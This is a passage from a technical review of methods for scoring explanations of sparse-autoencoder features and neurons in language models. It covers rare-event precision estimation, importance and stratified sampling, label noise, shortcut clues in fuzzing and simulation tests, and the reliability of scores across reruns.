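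The researchers found signs of this drawback when they varied the number of candidate explanations per feature from two to ten. With more candidates, the success rate rose, but the explanations became worse at describing what the model writes when the feature is artificially amplified. The researchers suggest that choosing explanations by their highest activation narrows their meaning. The test also includes texts that should not activate the feature. A model can write these about any unrelated subject, so they are unlikely to contain the triggers that a narrow explanation misses.

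In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) test whether features that seem to represent reasoning may instead respond to verbal cues that often accompany it. They inject tokens into texts to see whether particular words are enough to activate a feature, and they use a language model to look for counterexamples rather than typical examples. A passage of reasoning that does not activate the feature counts against the precision of the explanation "reasoning", and a passage without reasoning that activates it counts against recall.

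A researcher who uses only typical generated texts can still measure recall separately, by checking the explanation against natural texts on which the unit fires. Huang and colleagues did this in their audit of GPT-4's explanations, and the purity score in FADE serves the same purpose. This check would show that "'stop' after 'don't'" covers only 60% of the texts that activate the "stop" feature. It would also show whether any texts that activate the naval feature are about ships outside the Royal Navy.

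## Estimating precision cheaply for units that rarely fire

Near misses and generated texts can show that an explanation is too broad, but not how often it wrongly covers ordinary texts. A small sample of ordinary texts cannot show this either when the unit rarely fires.

### What a test without false alarms can guarantee

Take a unit that fires on one text in 10,000 and an explanation with a recall of 0.9. Suppose a scorer reads m random silent texts and finds that the explanation covers none of them. If the false-alarm rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)^m. A researcher who wants 95% confidence can rule out any f that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The largest f that remains satisfies:

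(1 − f)^m = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives m × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so:

f ≈ 3/m

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Putting the result into the base-rate formula gives the lowest precision consistent with a test that found no false positives.

| Silent texts without a false alarm | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | Guaranteed precision |
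|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 23% |
| 33,000 | 0.009% | 50% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 90% |

EleutherAI's first detection test used, for each feature, 20 random texts on which it did not fire, and the later version used 100. An explanation of this unit could get a perfect score on either test and still be wrong about more than 99% of the texts it covers. It could also be very good, but the score is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

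Good but imperfect explanations need even more texts. An explanation with 75% precision would produce about one false alarm in 33,000 texts on which the unit is silent, and that one false alarm raises the number of silent texts needed to guarantee 50% precision from about 33,000 to about 53,000.

Showing that an explanation is bad takes far less reading. If an explanation covers 10 of the first 1,000 random texts, it almost certainly covers at least 0.48% of ordinary text. The unit fires on only 0.01% of ordinary text, so the explanation's precision is at most about 2%. A researcher can first check each explanation against 1,000 texts, discard the explanations that match several, and reserve further reading for the others.

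### The one quantity that is expensive to measure

Let β be the share of ordinary texts that the explanation covers, π the unit's firing rate and r the explanation's recall. Then:

β × precision = π × r

Both sides give the share of texts that the explanation covers and on which the unit fires. *SCARCE* (2026), which deals with estimating how often rare failures occur, uses the same identity to work out a failure rate from the precision and recall of a detector. Here the firing rate is already known, so the identity gives precision instead:

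precision = πr / β

Both quantities in the numerator take little compute to measure. Running the model over 3 million texts finds about 300 on which this unit fires, enough to estimate π to within about 11%. The scorer then reads 100 of those texts, enough to estimate a recall of 0.9 to within about 6 percentage points. Only β takes a lot of compute to measure. Precision is 90% if the explanation covers one text in 10,000, but 9% if it covers one in 1,000.

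The direct way to measure β is to have the scorer read random texts. If an explanation is true of one text in 10,000, the scorer would have to read about a million texts to find 100 matches. At the detection prices Paulo and colleagues estimated, this would cost about $59 for one explanation and $5.9 million for 100,000 explanations.

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, derive the general rule. They consider a classifier's recall when the positive class is rare and labels are expensive. In the present problem, the expensive label is whether the explanation covers a text, and the unit's firing takes the place of the classifier's prediction, so what they call recall is the explanation's precision. For a standard error of w, the number of random texts that need labels is:

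N = G(1 − G) / (w²ε)

Here G is the precision, ε is the share of texts that the explanation covers, and w is the standard error. With G = 0.5, w = 0.05 and ε = 1/10,000, N is one million. The formula for accuracy has no ε, so estimating an accuracy of 50% to the same standard error takes only 100 labels.

Even a large random test set can give very uncertain estimates. In *Low-Shot Validation*, Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) estimated F1 for image classifiers that each detect one of 1,000 classes. With 50,000 random labelled images, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.055.

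### Importance sampling

With importance sampling, a researcher can skip most of the corpus and read mainly passages that are likely to match the explanation. Suppose a corpus has a million passages. The unit fires on 100 of them, and the explanation covers 90 of those. The explanation also covers 110 passages on which the unit does not fire, so its precision is 90 out of 200, or 45%. The researcher can easily find the 90 correct matches but not the 110 false alarms.

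1. A cheap model, such as a small classifier, estimates how likely the explanation is to apply to each of the million passages. Suppose its 1,000 highest-scoring passages include 180 of the 200 that the explanation covers.
2. The researcher draws 1,000 passages at random, 500 from this top group and 500 from the other 999,000.
3. A strong scorer reads each of the 1,000 and answers 1 if the explanation covers it and 0 if not.
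4. The researcher multiplies each answer by a weight, p/q. Here p is the chance that one uniform draw would pick that passage, and q is the chance that one draw under the actual scheme picks it.
5. The average of the weighted answers is the estimate of β.

For a passage in the top group, p is 1/1,000,000 and q is 0.5/1,000, so the weight is 0.002. For any other passage, q is 0.5/999,000 and the weight is about 2. The weights undo the oversampling, because a passage that the scheme picks 500 times as often as a uniform draw counts for 1/500 as much.

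The 500 passages from the top group contain about 90 matches, which contribute 90 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.00018, to the estimate of β, whose true value is 0.0002. If the other 500 passages contain no matches, the estimated precision is 0.00009/0.00018, or 50%, which is close to the true 45%. A uniform sample of 1,000 passages would contain no matches 82% of the time.

### Texts that the cheap model misses

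The 20 matches outside the top group make the estimate unreliable. The 500 draws from the other 999,000 passages include one of them about 1% of the time. When that happens, its large weight adds 0.002 to the estimate of β, and the estimated precision drops from 50% to about 4%. The estimate of β is statistically unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the correct value over many repetitions. But the estimated precision is slightly too high 99% of the time and far too low the other 1%.

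The error could be serious if the cheap model missed more matches. Suppose the explanation also applies to many incidental mentions that the cheap model does not recognise, so that the other 999,000 passages contain 2,000 matches instead of 20. True precision is then about 4%, but there is a 37% chance that the 500 draws include none of these matches, in which case the researcher would again report 50%.

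The rule of three also applies to the passages outside the top group. If 500 draws from them contain no match, up to about 0.6% could still be matches, or 6,000 passages, which is enough to reduce precision to 1.5%. Importance sampling therefore makes it possible to estimate precision from few draws, but the estimate is only as trustworthy as the assumption that the cheap model finds most of the matches.

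The texts on which the unit fires offer a partial check. The researcher already knows which 90 firing passages the explanation covers, and can count how many the cheap model placed in the top group. If it placed 81 there, it found 90% of them. Dividing the estimate of β by 0.9 raises it from 0.00018 to 0.0002 and gives the correct precision of 45%. *SCARCE* also corrects by dividing by a detector's recall, and notes that this is exact only if the detector's precision and recall are the same in the new population as in the labelled data.

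That assumption is doubtful here because texts that activate the unit may be clear examples of the concept, while the false alarms may be passing mentions that are harder to recognise. In the case with 2,000 missed matches, the cheap model could still find 90% of the matches on which the unit fires, and the correction would wrongly give 45%. A better check would be to have a language model write texts that mention the concept only in passing and see whether the cheap model ranks them highly.

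Marchant and Rubinstein also suggest drawing a fixed share of the sample uniformly from the whole corpus. If that share is 20%, no weight can exceed 5, so a single surprising answer cannot dominate a large sample. The uniform draws can also reveal a common kind of match that the cheap model misses, but if a kind occurs in only 20 of a million passages, 200 uniform draws would almost never include one.

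### Which texts to oversample

Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2010), in *Active Estimation of F-Measures*, derived the sampling scheme that gives the estimate the smallest variance. Their result covers a family of scores that includes precision, recall and F1. For an explanation's precision, P, it reduces to a simple rule when every text in the corpus counts equally:

q ∝ (1 − P) × √c, if the unit fires on the text

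q ∝ P × √c, if the unit is silent

Here c is the probability that the explanation covers the text. Because of the square root, the scheme still samples a text with a 1% chance of being covered a tenth as often as one that is certain to be covered. When precision is high, it concentrates on silent texts, which contain the rare errors. At a precision of 0.9, it samples a silent text nine times as often as a firing text with the same c.

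The rule requires P, which is what the researcher wants to find, and an accurate c for every text. Sawade and colleagues used the classifier's own scores as probabilities, but these are often inaccurate for rare categories. Poms and colleagues therefore update both quantities as labels come in. They start with 10 labels, use them to convert the scores into better probabilities, calculate a new sampling scheme, and double the batch size each round. On image classifiers, this method estimated F1 as well as competing methods did, with as few as a tenth of the labels. With 100 labels, the variance of the estimate was 0.005, a standard deviation of about 0.07.

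Poms and colleagues get some of this saving by sampling only from the highest-scoring images for rare categories and widening the range in each round. This can miss positives that the classifier scored low, but they accept that bias because the reduction in variance far outweighs it in their tests. For explanations, the equivalent missed positives are texts that the explanation covers but on which the unit doesn't fire. Sampling this way would therefore miss the false alarms that make an explanation too broad.

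In their comparison, a method that labels only the highest-scoring images consistently overestimated F1 when there were few labels. Testing an explanation only on a unit's strongest activations has the same fault. An SAE feature's activation is also not much use for finding false alarms, because it is zero on nearly every text where the feature doesn't fire and so cannot rank those texts. The cheap model therefore has to rank texts by how well they fit the explanation.

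The scorer's answers depend only on the explanation and the text, so a researcher can reuse them to test the same explanation on another unit, such as a similar feature in a different SAE. Poms and colleagues found that labels chosen for one classifier also worked well for two others, with at most twice the mean squared error of labels chosen for the classifier being tested.

### A test on vision neurons

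*Beyond Top Activations* applies importance sampling to explanations of neurons in image models. Paying people to label all 50,000 test images for one neuron and one explanation would cost about $600, and doing this for a few thousand neurons could cost about $1 million. To choose a smaller set, the researchers use SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a phrase. They draw 20% of the images uniformly and the rest with probabilities based on SigLIP's estimate and the neuron's activation.

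This method matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about 13 to 15 times fewer images. Combining several raters' answers with Bayes' rule then cut the number of ratings per image to about a third. Together, the two changes reduced the cost about 40-fold. A study of 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations, with 180 images per pair and three raters per image, cost $2,160 instead of about $90,000.

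An earlier version of the work, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, reported larger savings. Sampling cut the cost by a factor of about 30 and combining ratings cut it by a factor of about 5, which together reduced it from an estimated $108,000 to $720. That version used 90 images and two raters, and estimated the raters' error rate at 13% from five neurons with clear concepts. The later version used ten neurons for this estimate and found an error rate of 23%.

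How much the sampling helps depends on the cheap model, SigLIP. The researchers simulated 180 labels for each of 2,048 neurons and grouped the neurons by how well SigLIP could detect the concept in the explanation. The table gives the average error in the estimated correlation as a share of the true correlation.

| SigLIP's AUC for the concept | Neurons | Error with uniform sampling | Error with guided sampling |
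|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

Guided sampling cuts the error by a factor of more than seven when SigLIP recognises the concept almost perfectly. It barely helps when SigLIP does little better than guessing, but it doesn't increase the error. SigLIP was almost perfect for about half of the neurons, partly because the explanations in this test were ordinary object categories, which it handles well. Explanations of language-model features are often about grammar or context, and a text model that takes little compute may be less reliable on those.

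The study estimates correlation rather than precision. For a unit that rarely fires, correlation is roughly the square root of precision times recall, so if recall is known, precision can be calculated by squaring the correlation and dividing by recall. Squaring magnifies any error in the correlation. With 180 images and three raters, and with SigLIP's predictions used to help interpret the ratings, the researchers expected an error of about 20% in each correlation. If the true correlation is 0.6 and recall is 0.9, precision is about 40%, but a correlation estimate 20% too low would give 26%, and one 20% too high would give 58%.

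The formula for choosing images would also need to change for rare units. It samples each image in proportion to:

|standardised activation × standardised concept label|

Standardising a number means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. For a yes/no unit that fires on one text in 10,000, the standardised activation is about 100 when the unit fires and −0.01 when it is silent. Among texts that the explanation covers, the formula would therefore make a text on which the unit fires about 10,000 times as likely to be chosen as one on which it is silent. The 20% of uniform draws would do little to correct this when matches are so rare. The sample would contain almost no false alarms, so a broad explanation could appear precise.

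The rule from Sawade and colleagues avoids this problem because it gives silent texts more weight as precision rises. Only the general procedure from the vision study carries over, in which a model that takes little compute guides the sampling, weights correct for the resulting bias, and some draws are uniform.

### Stratified sampling

A researcher can also sort the texts by the low-compute model's scores, divide them into groups called strata, and sample each group separately. *Accelerating Approximate Aggregation Queries with Expensive Predicates* (Kang, Guibas and colleagues, 2021) develops a two-stage version for databases. One example is estimating the average number of viewers for television footage that shows a particular politician. The database already contains the viewing figures, but finding the politician requires a face-recognition model that takes a lot of compute to run.

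Precision has the same structure. It is the average of a cheap quantity (1 if the unit fires and 0 if it does not) over the texts that pass an expensive test (whether the explanation covers them). The first stage labels a few texts from every stratum. It estimates two numbers for each stratum k: the share of texts that pass the test, p_k, and the standard deviation of the cheap quantity among those that pass, σ_k. The second stage divides the remaining labels in proportion to:

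√p_k × σ_k

More labels therefore go to strata where matches are common and the unit fires on some of them but not others. If the unit fires on every match in a stratum, σ_k is zero and further labels there would add little. The final estimate is:

precision = Σ p_k μ_k / Σ p_k

Here μ_k is the share of matches in stratum k on which the unit fires, and all strata are the same size. On six datasets of text, images and video, the method needed up to 2.3 times fewer labels than uniform sampling. Kang and colleagues show that a poor low-compute model makes the method less efficient but does not invalidate its results.

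But equal strata are too coarse for rare units. If the researcher divided the million passages in the earlier example into five equal strata, the top one would hold 200,000 passages and at most 200 matches. A first stage with 100 labels per stratum would find no match in the top stratum about 90% of the time, leaving nothing to guide the second stage. The top strata need to be much narrower, perhaps the first 1,000 passages, the next 10,000 and the next 100,000.

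A stratum with no match in the first stage gets no further labels in the second. Kang and colleagues calculate a confidence interval with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing labels. If a stratum's labels contain no match, resampling will never produce one, so the interval will not account for matches that the first stage missed. Setting a minimum number of labels for every stratum in the second stage would reduce this risk.

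Marchant and Rubinstein combine strata with importance sampling. They divide the data into 256 groups by classifier score and adjust how often they sample each group as labels arrive. They tested the method on seven datasets, some with more than 3,000 negatives per positive, and it matched or beat the alternatives on all but one. On a dataset of product listings with about 1,000 negatives per positive, uniform sampling and ordinary stratified sampling both had at least ten times the mean squared error of methods that oversampled likely positives. The advantage was smaller on datasets where positives were more common.

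### Retrieval and two-stage scoring

Embedding retrieval probably finds likely matches with the least compute. Searches for the texts closest to an explanation can reuse the same text vectors, so each explanation takes very little compute.

Like embedding scoring, retrieval works best for explanations about topics and is less reliable for those about particular words or grammatical patterns. The closest texts also tend to be typical examples of the concept, and the unit may fire on those more often than on incidental mentions. Precision among the top 100 results may therefore be higher than precision on ordinary text. Drawing a weighted sample based on the similarity scores avoids this problem, though it can still miss matches with very low similarity.

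A cheap language model can instead read every passage and send the ones it accepts to a strong scorer. Suppose the cheap model accepts 90% of the passages that match the explanation and 1% of the rest. Of the million passages, it would accept 180 that match and about 10,000 that don't. The strong scorer would then read about 10,200 passages instead of a million and remove nearly all the false matches. It would miss the 20 matches that the cheap model rejected, so it should also read a random sample of the rejected passages.

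Two-stage scoring is worthwhile only if the weaker scorer uses much less compute than the stronger one, because the weaker scorer still has to run on the whole corpus. This may be acceptable for a few explanations, but a million features would require a million passes over the corpus, so embeddings or keyword searches would have to narrow down the texts first.

If the cheap scorer is accurate enough, the strong one may add little. In *Beyond Top Activations*, using SigLIP alone gave only about 15% more error than the human study. With a budget of 100 human ratings per neuron, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as SigLIP combined with those ratings. The combination was best for budgets between 100 and 1,000 ratings, and human ratings alone were best above that.

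### Mistakes in the labels

All of these methods assume the final labels are correct, but for a rare concept, most "yes" labels can be mistakes. If raters are wrong 13% of the time and the concept appears in one text in 1,000, only 0.67% of their "yes" labels are right. With an error rate of 23%, only 0.33% would be right.

Subtracting the expected number of mistakes would work only if the researcher knew the error rate almost exactly. In this example, 13.07% of labels are "yes". If the researcher assumed an error rate of 12.9% instead of 13%, their corrected estimate would be that 0.23% of texts contain the concept, more than twice the true share. If they assumed 13.1%, the estimate would be negative.

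Combining several raters' answers is more reliable than relying on one. If raters have an error rate of 13% and make their mistakes independently, each "yes" multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7. The table shows the result for a random text and for a text from the top group in the importance-sampling example, where 18% of passages are matches.

| Raters who all say "yes" | Concept in one text in 1,000 | Concept in 18% of texts |
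|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 59% |
| 2 | 4% | 91% |
| 3 | 23% | 99% |
| 4 | 67% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 93% | more than 99.9% |

Choosing likely texts therefore reduces the number of raters needed as well as the number of texts. In the vision study's simulation with an error rate of 23%, combining ratings without importance sampling needed 25 times as many evaluations as using both methods, and uniform sampling with a majority vote needed 40 times as many.

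In practice, raters' mistakes are not fully independent. In the full vision study, agreement between raters was low, at 0.27 and 0.19 for the two models, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement came from ambiguous or poor explanations, including "Undetermined Selectivity". Language models share this problem, and asking the same model five times may repeat one mistake five times. Scorers from different developers are more likely to make different mistakes, but they can still interpret a vague explanation the same way.

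With importance sampling, some scoring mistakes also distort the estimates much more than others. In the earlier example, a passage from outside the top group has about 1,000 times the weight of one inside it. If the strong scorer wrongly accepts 1% of passages, it will accept about five of the 500 from outside the group by mistake. These five mistakes would raise the estimate of β from 0.0002 to about 0.01 and lower the estimated precision from about 50% to 0.9%. Four similar mistakes inside the top group would hardly change the result. The researcher should therefore have several different models, or a person, check every "yes" from outside the top group, which here means rereading only about five passages.

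## Whether a high score depends on the explanation at all

Every estimate of precision or recall relies on a scorer to decide which texts an explanation covers. The estimate is meaningful only if the scorer's answers depend on the explanation. If the scorer can infer the answers from how the test is built, it could do well with any explanation, or with none.

### Shuffled explanations and rules that never read them

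Researchers in natural language inference ran into the same problem in 2018. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes a simple classifier that does well using only the second sentence, because the crowd workers who wrote the second sentences left clues in them. For example, they often wrote a "neither" sentence by adding a purpose, such as providing for a family. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) tests a similar classifier and argues that a real test of inference should depend on both sentences.

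The usual control is to give the scorer a random explanation or another unit's explanation. Paulo and colleagues found that random explanations had a median score of 0.51 on detection, fuzzing and embedding, which is close to guessing. *CoSy* reports a similar check on 50 output neurons of vision models, in which true explanations scored high and random ones low.

A low score for shuffled explanations shows that the scorer uses the explanation, but a high score with the original explanation may still depend partly on other clues. For example, a fuzzing scorer might reject every passage when the explanation is irrelevant, and otherwise look for clues in the marks. It would score 0.5 with shuffled explanations, but it could score close to 1 with a vague explanation of the right subject.

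*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* therefore adds a second control, the best score a rule can get based on how the test was built, without reading the explanation or the text. By this standard, a score is evidence about an explanation only if the scorer beats the rule with the real explanation and does not beat it with a shuffled one.

### Counting the marks in a fuzzing test

Chen applied this control to fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, in which a scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit an explanation. The main sample has 500 random features from an SAE for GPT-2 small, with 1,001 runs by language-model scorers.

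In passages where the feature fires, the code that builds these tests marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in the passage. In passages where it doesn't fire, the code marks as many tokens as had any activation in the average firing passage, rounded up. Suppose a feature has activations of 10, 2 and 1 on three tokens of every firing passage. The code then marks one token in each firing passage and three in each of the others, so counting the marks is enough to get every answer right.

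In the real tests, silent passages averaged 3.6 marks and firing passages averaged 1.9. Chen's main rule answers "no" if a passage has the number of marks used for silent passages, and "yes" otherwise. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. The rule never misclassifies a silent passage, so it must misclassify about 6% of the firing ones.

This rule has an unfair advantage because it uses the number of marks in the silent passages. Chen also tried two rules that don't use this number, and tested them again on 500 new features after fixing their definitions.

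| Scorer or rule | GPT-2, first 500 features | GPT-2, 500 new features | Gemma 2 2B, 12 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Count the marks, given the number for silent passages | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| "Yes" if the passage has fewer marks than the most in the run | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.837 |
| "Yes" if the marks form one unbroken stretch | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.730 |

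Both fairer rules beat the language models on GPT-2. On Gemma, one did worse than the language models, and the other's lead could be due to chance.

Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them by rerunning a version of the scoring code. The rerun code reproduced the order of the passages in all 2,030 stored runs checked, which is good evidence that the rebuilt marks are right.

The current version of delphi, EleutherAI's library, has a similar flaw. It marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every silent passage. Only 4.3% of firing passages have a mark there, so a rule that checks only this position has a balanced accuracy of 0.978. This result comes from Chen's own copy of delphi's procedure. Detection tests have no marks, so none of these rules works on them.

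### Position clues in short passages

In Neuronpedia's stored passages for the GPT-2 features, token position is another clue to where a feature fires. The passages are 17 tokens long and centred on the feature's strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91.3% of the passages where the feature fires. In a simulation test built from these passages, a rule that predicts firing only on the ninth token gets an average correlation of 0.732 without using the explanation.

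A simplified case shows why this is so high. Suppose a test has 20 passages in which only the ninth token activates the feature, always equally strongly, and five in which nothing does. The rule predicts 25 activations and gets 20 right, so it has 80% precision and full recall, and its correlation is 0.89. Such passages are therefore unsuitable for simulation unless researchers cut them differently. This does not show that any published score is too high, because Neuronpedia stores no simulation scores.

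### Credit within texts and between texts

A simulation can correlate with a neuron's true activations by finding the right texts, without finding the right tokens within them. Chen sampled 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons in OpenAI's 2023 simulation data. GPT-4's simulations of them had an average correlation of 0.160 with the true activations. Predicting each text's true average activation on every token of that text gets 0.288.

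To see how a rule with no knowledge of tokens can do this, write each activation as the average for its text plus the token's deviation from that average. The deviations add up to zero within each text, so they are uncorrelated with the averages. The overall correlation then splits into two parts:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between the actual and predicted deviations, and r_b is the correlation between the actual and predicted text averages, weighted by length. η² is the share of the variance in the actual activations that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. The r_w term gives credit for finding the right tokens within a text, and the r_b term for telling texts apart.

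If a prediction is the same for every token in a text, it has no deviations from its average for that text, so the within-text part is zero, η̂ is 1, and the correlation is r_b × η. The correlation is highest when the prediction for each text is that text's true average, because r_b is then 1 and the correlation equals η.

η depends on how much of each text activates the neuron. Suppose a neuron fires in five of ten 64-token excerpts, always with the same strength. η is 0.09 if it fires on one token in each of those five, 0.26 if it fires on eight, and 0.58 if it fires on 32. Between-text credit therefore matters most for neurons that stay active through long stretches of text.

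Top-and-random sampling makes this credit easier to get, because the strongest excerpts usually have much higher average activations than the random ones. OpenAI's released files list each neuron's five strongest excerpts first. A rule that predicts 1 throughout those five and 0 elsewhere gets a correlation of 0.227 and beats GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 could not have used this rule because it was not told the order.

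An explanation can deserve credit for predicting differences between texts. If a neuron is active throughout articles about baseball, "articles about baseball" is a good description of it. But the overall correlation doesn't show whether an explanation identifies individual tokens or only the subjects of texts. The 0.288 figure is also a demanding standard, because no real scorer knows the true averages. GPT-4's average within-text correlation was 0.143, so its simulations contained some information about individual tokens.

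The split also affects comparisons between scorers. Chen ran Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers instead of writing text, on the same neurons and explanations. Jev's average correlation was 0.197, 0.037 higher than GPT-4's, but 0.027 of that lead came from telling texts apart. When Chen used rank correlation instead, Jev had no lead over GPT-4.

### Whether the scorers use the clues

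A rule can beat a scorer that never uses the same clue. To test whether the scorer used it, Chen gave each silent passage the marks of a firing passage of the same length. This removed the clue, and the main counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, the model behind half of the stored runs, changed by only −0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.005 to 0.003), so Llama was evidently not counting marks.

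Google had retired Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had produced the other half, so Chen used Gemma 3 27B instead. Gemma's score rose by 0.028 when the clue was removed, though a quarter of its replies were in a format the code could not read.

Gemini may have used the position of the marks. In the stored runs, it accepted firing passages 24 percentage points less often when their middle token was unmarked. For Llama, the difference was 4 points and could be due to chance. Passages with an unmarked middle token may also be harder to judge, but I would then expect a larger drop for Llama too.

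To see whether the clues have misled anyone about which SAEs or features are better, Chen looked at one published comparison, in which Paulo and colleagues reported a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for a Gemma 2 9B SAE with 131,000 features and 0.73 for one with 16,000. The counting rule does better on the smaller SAE, so a scorer that counted marks would have narrowed this gap rather than caused it. In the rerun, removing the clue changed the gap between Llama's scores for the two SAEs by only 0.004. However, Llama scored the smaller SAE slightly higher both with and without the clue, by an amount that could be chance, so the rerun does not confirm the published order.

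Chen also compared Jev's simulation scores for 49 features on the stored passages and on passages without the position clue. The two feature rankings had a correlation of 0.73, and the planned test did not show that the clue had changed the order. This is only weak evidence that the order was unaffected. When Chen deliberately planted a clue, it raised the scores but hardly changed the ranking, so nobody knows whether the test would detect a real reordering. We can learn little about the explanations from how high these scores are, but the published rankings may still be right.

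A scorer trained on such passages is more likely to learn the clues in them. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens fire in the stored passages, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without explanations still reached 0.438, or 83% of that. This is a reason to check how much simulators trained on real activations, such as the one Choi and colleagues built for Llama, depend on the explanation.

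### Scores on passages without the clues

Chen then built a cleaner simulation test from ordinary web text. For each of the 49 features, the test uses about five 64-token passages that activate the feature, with the peak activation at a random position, and five random passages. The table gives average correlations.

| Scorer or rule | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
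| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| True average of each text | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Middle token only | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Jev did better with the real explanation for 46 of the 49 features. Of its 0.331, 0.285 came from finding tokens within passages and only 0.045 from telling passages apart. So these explanations contain information about when the features fire that a scorer can use. Jev's lead over the rule with true averages is less certain because it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

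On the stored passages, Jev had scored 0.478. Chen traced the difference mainly to passage length. In a separate experiment with 43 features, shortening passages from 64 tokens to 17 raised Jev's score by 0.084, while centring them on the peak lowered it by only 0.006. A likely reason is that longer passages have more tokens where the feature is inactive but a scorer can wrongly predict activation, which lowers precision.

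Chen recommends reporting, beside every score, the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation, along with the within-text part of simulation scores. Chen also recommends that test builders cut passages at random positions, choose the marks for passages where the neuron is silent in the same way as for those where it fires, and keep the start-of-text marker. When Chen recalculated activations for the stored passages, their median correlation with Neuronpedia's was 0.98 with the marker and 0.08 without it.

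### Repeating a test with different choices

Chen's controls keep the test the same and change or remove the explanation. Van der Ben and colleagues instead scored the same features repeatedly while changing the rest of the procedure. They used two models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, with about 250 features in most conditions. They varied the procedure across four text collections, five random draws of activating texts, two explainers and four wordings of each explanation. They also compared three SAE designs. Gemini Flash did all the scoring, using simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, the FADE score that corresponds to recall.

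Their main measure is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

It is 1 if each feature gets the same score every time, and close to 0 if scores for the same feature vary as much as scores for different features. They treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good. Each cell gives the Pythia result first, then the Apertus result.

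| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Detection is the most stable overall, and fuzzing has poor stability in every row. But the average fuzzing scores were only 0.51 to 0.57, and guessing gives 0.5. If nearly every feature scores close to chance, there are few lasting differences between features for the ICC to measure. The result is therefore a reason to doubt this version of fuzzing more than the method in general.

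Redrawing the texts at random made scores severely unstable. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Checking that the explanations agreed would not have revealed this instability.

Something other than ordinary sampling error seems to be involved. The table gives the average simulation score over all the features in each draw.

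| Draw | Pythia 160M | Apertus 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 4 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

If the researchers had drawn texts independently for each feature, averages over this many features should differ by only a few hundredths. Instead they differ by about 0.6, and the pattern is the same for two unrelated models. Perhaps each draw used the same random seed for every feature and so picked texts of the same rank from every feature's list, but the study does not discuss this. Purity shifted in a similar way, while detection and fuzzing did not.

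The simulation prompt may also have contributed. The study describes simulation as predicting activations on tokens, but its printed prompt calls for one number per text. If the researchers used that prompt, their score measures only whether an explanation distinguishes between texts. A correlation over a few texts also varies widely by chance.

### Rankings of features and comparisons of SAEs

The highest-ranked features also changed between draws. A shift that affects every feature equally would lower the ICC but would not change the rankings. Two random sets of ten from Pythia's 239 features would share 0.4 features on average. With simulation, the top tens from different draws overlapped slightly less than that. With detection, they shared about one feature on Pythia and no more than chance on Apertus. Fuzzing had the most overlap, with two or three features shared. When only the wording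 of the explanations changed, detection's top tens shared about nine features.

The detection test uses at most ten activating texts and ten others, so many features tie and their rankings are partly arbitrary. The ten "most interpretable" features from a single small test would probably change with a new sample of texts.

Van der Ben and colleagues also measured how much each source contributed to the variation in scores. For simulation on Pythia, they attributed 50% to the random draw, 38% to the text collection and 2% to the SAE design. The design's share was at most 3% for every score on both models, except for detection on Apertus, where it was 15%. Some of the variation between text collections may be real, since a feature can behave differently in computer code and in encyclopedia articles. But rankings also disagreed between the Pile and C4, two general collections where real differences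 in behavior are less likely.

These percentages do not show that SAE designs are equally interpretable. They come from three designs per model, and for Apertus one design averaged 0.70 on detection while the other two averaged 0.62. Averaging over features also largely cancels random errors in individual scores, as in Chanin's repeated runs of SAEBench, but it does not remove a shift shared by every feature. Average simulation scores differed by about 0.6 between draws but by less than 0.2 between designs, so two papers testing different SAEs on different draws could easily rank them wrongly.

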